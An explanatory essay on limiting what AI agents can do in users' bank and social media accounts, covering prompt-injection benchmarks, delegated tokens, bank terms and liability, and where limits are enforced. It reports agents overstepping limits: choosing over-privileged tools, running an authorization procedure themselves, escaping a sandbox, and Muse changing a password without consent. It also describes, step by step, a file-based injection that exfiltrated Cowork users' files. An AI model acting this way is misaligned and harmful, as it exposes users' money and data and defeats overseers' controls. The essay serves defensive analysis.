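Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite with email, calendar and files. The agent receives a user's task, such as changing a scheduled rent payment, and calls tools that operate on invented data. The benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in the data the tools return. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker tasks, for 144 combinations. The Slack workspace is the closest of the four settings to social media, but it has no public posts for strangers to comment on.

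Researchers report both attack success (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants) and the share of user tasks the agent completes. They need both measures because an agent that refuses everything would have a perfect security score.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little effect on the tasks completed. They automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. The first policy reduced attack success to 2.5 percent without any updates, so most of the protection came from the policy based on the user's original request. The researchers left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because these stay within the permissions the task needs. In another team's test of Progent, reported in *Bounded Agents* (2026),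 no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7 percent of the bank tasks and 88.5 percent of the office tasks while under attack.

Results for undefended agents have changed a lot with newer models. The GPT-4o figures below come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the GPT-4.1 and Qwen figures from *Kairos* (2026), the DeepSeek figures from *GRAD* (2026), and the Gemini and Claude figures from *aiAuthZ* (2026). Dashes mark figures that *Kairos* reports only as an average over all four settings.

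| Model, no defence | Setting | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 test tasks | 45.7% | 67.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bank | 43.1% | – | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Slack | 88.6% | – | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Bank | 27.8% | – | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Slack | 64.8% | – | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Bank | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Slack | 5% | 100% | 85% |
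| Gemini 3 Flash | Bank | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Bank | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks and samples differ. The DeepSeek bank figures rest on ten attacks and those for Gemini and Claude on twenty each. Still, several recent models resist the benchmark's standard attacks without help, so limiting permissions can improve little on their results. The other columns matter too, because the Claude agent never did what the attacker wanted but also completed none of the user's tasks under attack. A stranger who only wanted to stop the bill from being paid would have succeeded.

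A model may also be less safe than its resistance to standard attacks suggests. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks tailored to the defence being tested. When DeepSeek-v4-Pro used a filter for injected text, no standard attack succeeded, but the new ones succeeded in 13.2 percent of attempts in the banking tests. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

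It is less clear how much limiting permissions reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. AgentDojo includes a simple defence called the tool filter, in which a language model picks the tools that a task needs before the agent starts and removes the rest. With GPT-4o, it lowered attack success from 45.7 to 6.5 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In *The Same Zero* (2026), which used DeepSeek-chat in the bank setting, the same defence lowered attack success from 4.3 percent to zero, but tasks completed fell from 86.6 to 25 percent. The filter probably removed tools that the agent needed. In the 2026 test of Claude and Gemini, a strict list of permitted payees cut completed tasks from 100 to 80 percent because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Such a list would also block a user's first payment to a new electricity supplier.

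Narrow permissions are hardest to work out for vague requests, which were also the requests where attacks succeeded most often in *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks. The paper sorts user tasks by how much they leave to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 23.2 percent at the middle level and 13.9 percent when the user specified everything.

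## Giving the agent a password or a limited permission

An agent that logs in with the user's password, or works in a browser session she has opened, acts as the user. The bank then applies her own permissions, not any smaller set that a solver or a policy worked out for the task. An agent can also act for the user through delegated access, a separate grant that is limited and revocable and doesn't involve her password.

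Banks already let customers give other people limited account access without sharing their own passwords. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer can appoint a delegate, who enrolls with a separate username and password. Some delegates can only view balances and transactions, while others can also make specified transactions. A relative who had the customer's own password could do everything the customer can.

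For an agent, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Acting as the user | Acting for the user |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the user can, including savings and loans | What the grant covers, as finely as the service divides its scopes |
| Whether the service can tell agent from owner | Only by inference from behaviour | Yes, from the agent's own credential |
| Whether she can withdraw access alone | She can end a live session, but to withdraw a password she has to change it for every program that uses it | Yes, by revoking one grant |
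| What the log shows | A payment by the user | A payment by the agent on the user's behalf |

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that have the customer's password (Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*). National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) is therefore a little too strong in describing such an agent as indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems. Banks presumably rely on signs such as the speed of the clicks or the network the login comes from, and an agent on the user's own laptop probably gives fewer of them. Telling a harmless agent from a malicious one is even harder. According to Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, 52 percent of banks can't do this, compared with an average of about 40 percent across industries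 (American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*).

An agent could tell a service that it is an agent. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website require agents to identify themselves at all times, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. National Law Review reports that Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer. A label would improve the log, and the bank could apply stricter rules to labelled traffic. But a label alone wouldn't reduce what a password gives access to, and a malicious agent could leave it off.

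The log matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent pays 842.00 instead of 84.20. If it logged in with the user's password, the bank's log shows that the user logged in and paid 842.00. Citi (2026) treats its records of activity under a customer's credentials as conclusive unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary, and the March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) has a similar clause. The user's best evidence that an agent made the mistake would be the records of the company that runs the agent, and that company may have reasons not to help.

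### A token that names both user and agent

With ordinary OAuth, the service can identify the program it issued a token to. That may be enough when the agent connects directly. If the agent goes through an intermediary such as Plaid, or hands part of the job to a helper, a token that identifies only one program may omit the one that made the decision.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, provides a way to name more than one party. For the electricity bill, it could work like this:

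1. The agent's software sends the bank's authorization server two tokens, one representing the user and one representing the agent. It also states what access it wants.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The user's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names a party entitled to do so.
3. The server issues a new token with the user as its subject and the agent as its actor.
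4. The agent attaches the new token to the payment request. The bank can then check that the user owns the account and that the agent may make payments from it, and it can record both names.

The relevant part of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-1047",
  "act": { "sub": "bill-agent" },
  "scope": "payments"
}
```

If the agent passes the payment to a helper, the helper becomes the current actor and the original agent's name moves one level deeper. Under the standard, the service bases its decision on the user and the current actor, and keeps the earlier names only for information. The log contains the whole chain, but the bank can't rely on the standard alone to enforce a rule about who was in the chain.

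The standard calls this arrangement delegation. In impersonation, by contrast, the new token names only the user, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. The standard permits both, so a product that uses token exchange may still have its agent impersonate the user. Naming the agent in the token also doesn't narrow the token's scope. If the scope in the example were `full`, the agent could take out a loan, and the log would correctly attribute the loan to the agent. The token doesn't solve the confused deputy problem either, because it shows the bank which agent requested a payment but not that a forged bill prompted the request.

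### Agents in customers' accounts

On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that the report relied on unnamed sources at the banks. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills says that many customers had given an agent their username and password, contrary to the bank's terms. In other cases, she says, Axios found evidence that agents appeared to have acted without the customer's authorization. In one case, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

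This is thin evidence of harm, because Axios didn't say how many accounts were involved or identify any confirmed losses, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That statement is also weak evidence, because a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an agent the customer authorized from one that has gone rogue (Mother Jones).

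David Sacks, whom CBS News identifies as the White House AI czar, distinguished user-authorized agents, such as Muse, from "true unauthorized/rogue agents that could constitute cyberattacks". He argued that most of the activity in the Axios story was customers sharing credentials so that agents could act for them, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. He favoured support for agents that users direct, with read-only access as an interim step. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his example of a better arrangement, an American Express connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

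Sacks seems right that letting an agent into an account isn't hacking, but his distinction is between kinds of agents, and the harder question is which actions the user authorized. If a user lets an agent in to pay 84.20 and it pays a thief because of a forged bill, the agent is user-authorized in his sense even though she never authorized that payment. The banks use "unauthorized" in another sense, for agents they haven't approved themselves.

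### What each bank blocked

Several banks had announced restrictions before the Axios story. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank wouldn't give just any outside agent access. Citi and Charles Schwab set out their positions on October 16. The table draws on National Law Review, IBTimes UK, The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) and, for PNC, Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*.

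| Institution | What it blocks or forbids | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through providers such as Plaid |
| Citi | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Is working with agent makers so that a person approves money leaving the account |
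| Wells Fargo | No general block, but it may restrict or block particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk |
| PNC | Payments and transfers started by outside agents, from December 19, 2026 | Exceptions to which the bank expressly consents |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agents that try to log in, including Muse | Planned connections for balances and research that can't move money |

The number of attempts was apparently small, as Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, spoke of blocking them "in the 'tens and twenties'" each week. Schwab's planned read-only connections would use the Model Context Protocol, but IBTimes UK notes that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so that limit would come from the permissions Schwab sets.

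Besides security, the banks have a financial reason to object. The Paypers reports a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that agents could move households' idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 percent, when the average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The security argument may still be right, and a shared password does give an agent far too much access. But the banks' financial interest is a reason to watch whether they offer limited permissions for payments, which would address much of the security objection and still let customers move their savings. JPMorgan has given no timeline for direct access by agents.

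US law doesn't currently require banks to let agents connect without the user's password. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with third parties that a customer authorizes, free of charge and through a dedicated interface. A federal court blocked enforcement, and in August 2026 the CFPB asked the White House to review a proposal to reconsider the rule. According to National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. The original rule covered the account and routing numbers that a third party needs to start a bank transfer, so an agent authorized under it might have been able to pay the electricity bill without the user's password.

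### The new account terms

The banks also changed who bears the loss. Citi added a section on third-party agents to its Online User Agreement in November 2026. In October the bank had said it did not permit such agents to log in, but in the new section it only cautions against using them. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorized by her, even if it misreads her instructions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". She also has to monitor the agent, and by giving it access she authorizes Citi to disclose her information to it.

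If the credentials that the customer gave to an agent are stolen or leak to other people or agents, Citi will treat what they do as authorized too. The sentence on leaked credentials lacks the exception for applicable law that appears in the sentence on the agent's errors. Citi also defines an agent broadly, including software that takes "non-autonomous action" on the customer's behalf, which read literally might cover a password manager. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

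Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on November 24, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The bank already had a similar rule for human delegates, whose transactions count as the customer's own even if she didn't want or intend them. The new terms add a duty to prove revocation. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that a customer must withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep evidence that she did and show it to the bank on request, and that she remains responsible until the bank has been told. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Delegated access would largely remove this problem, because the bank would issue the permission and keep the record of when it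 ended.

Realtid reports that JPMorgan Chase changed its Digital Services Agreement on October 27, and National Law Review reports that the update takes effect on January 1, 2027. The updated agreement bars third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials. A customer who still gives an outside agent access accepts the risks and losses, including those from actions she didn't intend, and the bank will rely on the agent's instructions as if they were hers. The bank's website terms already made users responsible for agents that misinterpret instructions or exceed their authority.

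PNC's agreement places stricter limits on what an agent may do. According to Webnews, a customer can't authorize an outside agent to start a payment or transfer unless the bank expressly consents. The rule covers the electricity bill however the agent gets access to the account, so the agent could prepare the payment, but the user would have to make it.

### Who pays under Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what a bank can make a consumer pay for unauthorized electronic transfers, whatever their contract says. If a customer reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days, her liability is generally limited to $50. It can reach $500 if she reports later, and more if she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of a statement that shows it.

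Press accounts disagree about whether this protects someone who gave an agent her password. Engadget considers her highly unlikely to get her money back, because she handed over access voluntarily. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warnings don't automatically override federal protections. The regulation supports each position in different cases.

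Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which she gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom she furnished the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device can be a card, a code or another means of access, and Wells Fargo's agreement expressly includes a username and password. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker her access device and the authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until she notifies the bank.

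If the commentary were applied to an agent, the agent would be treated like the co-worker who exceeded his instructions. A user who gave it her password to pay 84.20 would bear the loss if it paid 842.00 or paid the wrong person by mistake. The new bank terms would add little to what the law already provides.

A user has the strongest argument for protection when a thief steals her password from the company that runs the agent. She furnished the password to that company, not to the thief, so the exception doesn't seem to apply. Under the commentary, a bank can't use her negligence to increase her liability. The CFPB also said in 2021, in published questions and answers, that a bank can't rely on an agreement that waives Regulation E's protections because a consumer shared her account information with a third party, since the Act forbids such waivers. Citi's sentence on leaked credentials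 therefore probably wouldn't hold against her, though she would have to know that she could challenge it.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. When a forged bill leads the agent to pay a criminal, the bank can argue that the agent had the password and exceeded its authority, so the user should bear the loss. She can argue that the criminal really started the transfer, by fraud and without her authority. The CFPB's 2021 answers help her if a criminal tricks her into revealing her password, because the regulation doesn't treat that as furnishing it. But here the criminal tricked the software she had chosen to trust with the password, and never obtained it himself.

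An agent also may not fit the regulation's categories. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the recipient of the password would have to be the company behind the agent. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, a bank could argue that she made the transfer herself with a tool, so it can't be unauthorized. If she logged in herself and let the agent work in her session, she could reply that she never furnished an access device to anyone. Realtid reports that neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent counts as an authorized intermediary.

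Under either reading, notice to the bank matters because the exception for furnished access devices stops applying once the user tells the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized. Regulation E requires her to give notice but not to prove that she has also withdrawn the agent's authority elsewhere, so Wells Fargo's demand for evidence may go further than the law allows. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms both apply only as far as the law permits, according to Realtid. In a lawsuit over an unauthorized transfer, the Act also requires the bank to show that the transfer was authorized, whatever the contract says about the bank's records. If the user shared her password, though, the bank can begin by showing that the correct password was used.

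### Credential stores

Since few banks offer delegated access for payments, a user who wants an agent to pay a bill may still have to share a password. A credential store reduces one of the risks by keeping the password in a separate program that enters it on the login page, so the model never sees it. To pay the electricity bill, the agent opens the bank's website and asks the store to log in. The store checks that the address belongs to the bank, fills in the password and reports only whether the login worked. Some stores may also ask the user to confirm.

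A credential store that enters the password for the agent helps protect it from theft. An injected comment can't make the model repeat a password that was never in its input, and the password doesn't end up in the model's conversation history. If the store checks the site's address properly, it also won't enter the password on a convincing copy of the bank's website. The protection fails if the agent can read the password from the login form, so the store has to block the agent's access to the page while filling in the form. The agent may also be able to copy the browser's session cookie, a string that proves to the bank that someone has logged in. A thief who gets the cookie can use the account without the password until the session ends. The store is also an attractive target because it may hold thousands of customers' credentials.

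A password store does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the agent still acts as the user after logging in. A forged bill would be just as likely to trick the agent into paying it, and the bank's log would still show that the user made the payment.

Some designs, such as MiniScope, come closer to a limited permission by controlling the agent's requests as well as the password. This works when each call has a defined meaning, such as "make payment", but is much harder when the agent clicks on a web page. Muse also checks some of what its agent sends, but anything that gets through still reaches the bank as the customer's own action.

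## Who enforces the limit

If a user tells her agent to pay only the electricity company, it is less likely to pay anyone else, but it still can unless other software refuses those payments. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a similar distinction between training and instructions, which shape a model's tendencies, and limits on the environment it runs in, which set a hard boundary on what it can reach.

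An enforcement point is the component that checks an action against the permissions and can refuse it. A limit on an agent that works in someone's accounts can be put in four places. The model's instructions are an enforcement point only in a loose sense, since the model would be checking itself.

| Where the limit is | Information available there | What gets past it | Who has to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
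| Instructions to the model | The request and everything the agent has read, including any planted text | Misreadings, prompt injection, a needless choice of a stronger tool | The agent's maker, or the user in a sentence |
| The harness and other software around the agent | Each tool call and its values, often the request too | Harmful calls that fit the rules, and anything the agent does by another route | The agent's maker |
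| The browser | The site's address, the page and the clicks | Anything the agent does on a permitted site | The browser's maker |
| The bank's or platform's server | Every request to the account, with payee, amount and history | Permitted requests made for a bad reason | The bank or platform |

### Instructions to the model

The model can use a lot of context to judge whether an action makes sense. For example, it might recognize that electricity companies don't usually announce a new account number by email. But the same context can contain an attacker's text, which the model may follow. Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed, and a stranger who can comment on a public post can make many of them. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt,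 and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

The model has even fewer signs that an instruction is harmful when it comes from the user. In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A consumer could make the same mistake by copying a "prompt that sorts out your bills" from a stranger's post.

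Agents can also use more access than a task needs when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents picked a powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked. The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, each with a task and six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broader ones, such as an administrator's override. Every tool could complete the task by itself, which the researchers checked with two language models and then with human reviewers.

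Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if

there is a tool l in U with p(l) < p(h)

A narrow tool counted as available until the agent tried it. Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked on the second. The agent had up to five turns.

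Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Two small open models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9 percent and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent overall. Ten of the eleven models had a higher rate in the media scenarios, which include publishing, than in the business scenarios, which include finance. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, was 17.7 percent in media and 9.2 percent in business.

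The errors account for much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another example, a small Qwen model had to correct the time on a published article. The publishing system was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry in two minutes, but the model instead used an administrator's override that skipped the usual checks. An agent whose payment tool times out might similarly switch to a tool with full control of the bank account. Every narrow tool failed once by design, so the overall rates probably exaggerate how often this would happen with reliable tools, although real services do have outages.

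Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three small Qwen models. One was a security instruction in the prompt to prefer the minimum permissions and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same permission level before using a stronger one. The instruction made over-privileged choices less common, but it helped less once tools started failing, even though it covered that case.

The other remedy was further training. The models first learned from 1,994 example runs, then practised on 1,199 new requests. The main part of the reward was 1 for finishing with only narrow tools and −1 for using a broader tool before trying every narrow one. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, and the other two models ended at 39.7 and 18.9 percent. All three kept nearly all of their performance on general ability tests. The training used the same pattern of errors as the test,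 so the improvement could be smaller in real accounts.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach agents to avoid using more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Ministral-8B's over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent.

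None of the models in the study is its maker's newest, and newer ones may well be more careful. But even the best model in the study sometimes chose a broader tool, which the developer could have prevented completely by leaving the broader tools out.

### The agent's own software

The harness runs the agent's tool calls, so it can check each one first. MiniScope checks scopes at about this point, and Progent checks the values in a call. The harness is the easiest place for an agent's maker to set a real limit because no bank or social media company has to cooperate.

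The harness can also track where information came from. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a policy engine that inspects labels on the data before each tool call and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. An attacker can't change the labels, and the engine doesn't rely on the model's judgement. A policy can bar untrusted data from ever influencing a consequential action, and Microsoft presents this as preventing prompt injection.

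That policy would stop the agent from paying a forged bill that arrived by email, but it would also block a genuine emailed bill unless the user confirmed the payment or the details came from a trusted source. Replying to comments is a harder case, because every reply to a stranger is influenced by what the stranger wrote. If publishing under the user's name counts as consequential, the agent will have to ask the user about every reply. Otherwise, the policy won't protect against the agent posting a vile reply.

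A check in the harness only works if the agent can't get around it. In an early design, Microsoft kept the harness, the credentials and the code written by the model on the same machine. When one agent's token expired while it was working, the agent found the authorization procedure in the harness's code and carried it out itself. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the same program wouldn't have fixed the problem. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, to complete a task. No attacker was involved in either case. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles may try to get around security limits too.

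The harness can also have ordinary software faults. Outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder containing it. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings at startup, and those settings could include commands. Anthropic fixed these faults by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the settings.

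### Muse's Sentinel

The main check on Muse is a separate program called Sentinel. Meta (2026) says both programs run on the same virtual machine (a dedicated computer simulated in the cloud), but the system keeps them apart. Nothing Muse does is supposed to reach the internet without Sentinel's approval.

When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes it and asks the user if there is none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Sentinel can also block an action outright. Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice president quoted in the article, says that the harness runs in its own isolated cell without the real credentials and that the agent can't override Sentinel. This addresses the weakness in Microsoft's early design, because even a Muse agent that read all of its harness's code shouldn't find the user's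 password there or a way to switch off the check.

Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. A permission for one transaction would suit the electricity bill. How tightly Sentinel can enforce it presumably depends on how Muse reaches the bank. If Muse calls a payment tool, Sentinel can check the payee and amount against the permission. But if Muse clicks a button on the bank's website, Sentinel has to interpret the browser's request, ask the user to decide or trust the whole site.

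Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a language model may make some of its decisions. A separate model that reads only the proposed action would be harder to mislead than one that has just read a stranger's email, but it would still make mistakes. Fixed rules would be more predictable for payments, where the important values are a number and a name, but they would do little to distinguish a polite reply from an insulting one.

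Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?*, citing the New York Times, reports that staff testers saw Muse disobey orders, change a user's password without consent and push some of them to buy from fraudulent sites. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that outside researchers found a way past Sentinel after the launch, and that Meta fixed the flaw before they published it. Keeping a check like Sentinel separate from the agent still seems right, but new security software tends to have faults that years of use have removed from older software. Anthropic found the same with its own products, where the parts it had written itself failed and the standard isolation tools did not.

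### The browser

A browser can check which site the agent is about to open before the page loads. It can also inspect the page and the agent's clicks, but it is hard to tell from these what a click will do. The browser's maker can build these checks without the bank's help. Sometimes the browser's maker also makes the agent. Muse, for example, has a built-in browser that the user can watch.

One option is to block financial sites as a category. This protects the savings from anything the agent does in that browser, but the user has to pay the bill herself. The block also depends on a correct list of financial sites, which may omit a shop or social network that stores a payment card.

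A browser can let the agent work on a bank's site only while the user watches. She can then stop a payment to the wrong company if she notices it in time. But the agent may fill in a form faster than she can check an account number, and she saves little time if she has to watch the whole task.

Alternatively, the agent can browse logged out. This prevents the payment and the replies as reliably as a block would, but the agent can still look up the electricity company's prices or read a public post.

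Limiting an agent to a list of permitted sites, such as the user's bank and electricity company, may not stop it from sending out stolen data, because a permitted site could receive the data. Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work.

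An outside party reported the following attack:

1. The attacker got a malicious file into the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It uploaded them through Anthropic's interface with the attacker's key.
4. The program that checked outgoing traffic found an approved address and let the upload through, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

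The list worked exactly as its designers intended. Anthropic concluded that a permitted-site list is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function that any site on the list offers. If L is the list and F(s) is the set of functions at site s, the agent's permission is

⋃ F(s), for all s in L

For a bank, F(s) includes transfers from savings and new loans as well as bill payments. For a social network, it includes sending private messages to any member. An agent allowed to visit only that network could copy the user's messages to an attacker with an account there, without any data leaving the approved site.

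Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a program that inspects requests to its interface and passes only those with the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The same fix wouldn't protect the private messages, because the agent would be sending them from the user's own session with a valid credential. The browser would have to check the recipient, which requires detailed knowledge of how each site works. Social networks and banks can change their pages at any time, so somebody would have to keep updating the checks.

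### The bank's or platform's server

The bank's server receives every request to the account, whatever software sent it. It can also check the payee, the amount and the account's history. If the bank has issued a permission to pay the electricity company 84.20 once, its server can refuse a second payment even if the model, the harness and the browser have all failed.

As in the confused deputy problem, the server usually has no way to determine why the agent made a request. Anthropic notes that after planted text causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. Similarly, Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs, so the company put its fix for Cowork inside the virtual machine, the only place where a request's origin could be identified.

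This limit also takes the most cooperation, because only the bank can define, issue and check a narrow payment permission. A service can block an agent far more easily than it can build permissions for one. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its website, saying that Muse hadn't identified itself as an agent and that Meta didn't have permission to use the service this way (Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit*). Customers who try to shop there through Muse now get a notice that the agent violates Amazon's conditions of use. Like the banks' blocks, Amazon's depends on recognizing agents, and it stops harmless purchases along with harmful ones.

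Another company's server can sometimes enforce part of the limit. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which generates a card number that works only once, so a thief who finds it after the purchase can't use it. The shop can presumably treat it like any other card number. If the electricity company takes cards, the agent could pay the bill this way without entering the user's bank account. But the agent could still pay a forged bill, unless Link also limits the amount and the recipient.

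Software near the agent has better information about what the user wanted, while the server has better control over what happens to her account. Sharma and colleagues' PAuth combines these advantages by giving the bank a signed copy of the task, though this also tells the bank more about her. Without PAuth or something similar, the bank can enforce a limit of one payment of 84.20 to the electricity company, but it has to rely on someone else's claim that she wanted that payment.

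## What makes an action high-stakes or low-stakes

Software that can refuse an action or ask the user about it needs a way to decide which actions to refuse or ask about. By default, Meta's agent Muse asks about only some actions. Meta says Muse is meant to ask where "consent matters" and to act alone in "low-risk" situations. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* points out that this requires trusting Meta's AI to know what is low-risk. Its writer connected Spotify and a restaurant-booking service, reasoning that the damage from bad playlists or a table at the wrong restaurant would be easy to contain.

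The stakes of an action are how much harm it can do and how hard that harm is to undo. Treating all banking actions as high-stakes and all social media actions as low-stakes is a common shortcut that is roughly right for many people but misclassifies some important actions.

### The parts of stakes

The possible loss from a payment is its amount, but bank regulators also consider other factors. FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, guidance that a council of US bank regulators issued in 2021, lists factors that have been used to identify high-risk transactions: the amount and number of payments, the sensitivity of the information, whether the transaction is irrevocable, and the likelihood and impact of fraud. An older definition, which the Federal Reserve and other agencies kept in 2011, classified both access to customer information and moving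 money to other people as high-risk.

Judging whether the user can undo the harm is often complicated. For *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), Zhang, Schoop and colleagues held workshops with 12 specialists to classify the consequences of actions in phone apps. They started with three levels of reversibility and ended with five, because some actions are reversible only for a limited time and others get harder to reverse at each stage. For example, some messaging apps let the sender retract a message within two minutes, and a shopper can easily cancel an order until it ships. The researchers also classified the effects that remain after a reversal, such as a notification someone has already received.

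The stakes depend partly on how long the user takes to notice a mistake, because some losses grow over time. If the agent mistakenly signs her up for a $15 monthly subscription, she loses $15 if she notices on the first statement and $180 if it takes her a year. Under Regulation E, a customer who is slow to report a stolen card may also be liable for more of the loss.

An action can also harm people other than the user. A post can mislead its readers, and a private message can reveal what a friend said in confidence. The workshop participants added harm to others as a separate category, partly because a recipient can't "unsee" sensitive information. The user may do less to prevent this kind of harm because she doesn't bear it herself.

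People seem to find it easier to judge an action's overall stakes than to judge individual factors such as reversibility. Zhang and colleagues asked trained annotators whether they would let an agent take an action without asking, want to confirm it first, or insist on doing it themselves. The first two annotators agreed on this overall rating 95.0 percent of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5 percent of the time. A rule that depends on whether an action is "irreversible" therefore needs to define that term precisely.

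### An expected-loss calculation

The size of a loss and its likelihood can be combined into an expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar months:

expected loss = probability of failure × amount lost

Suppose that each month there is a 1 percent chance that the agent makes a serious error or that somebody hijacks it, and that the user then loses all the money the agent can reach. The 1 percent is only for illustration. If the agent can reach 12,000, the expected loss is

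0.01 × 12,000 = 120 a month

If the agent can spend at most 100 a month, it is

0.01 × 100 = 1 a month

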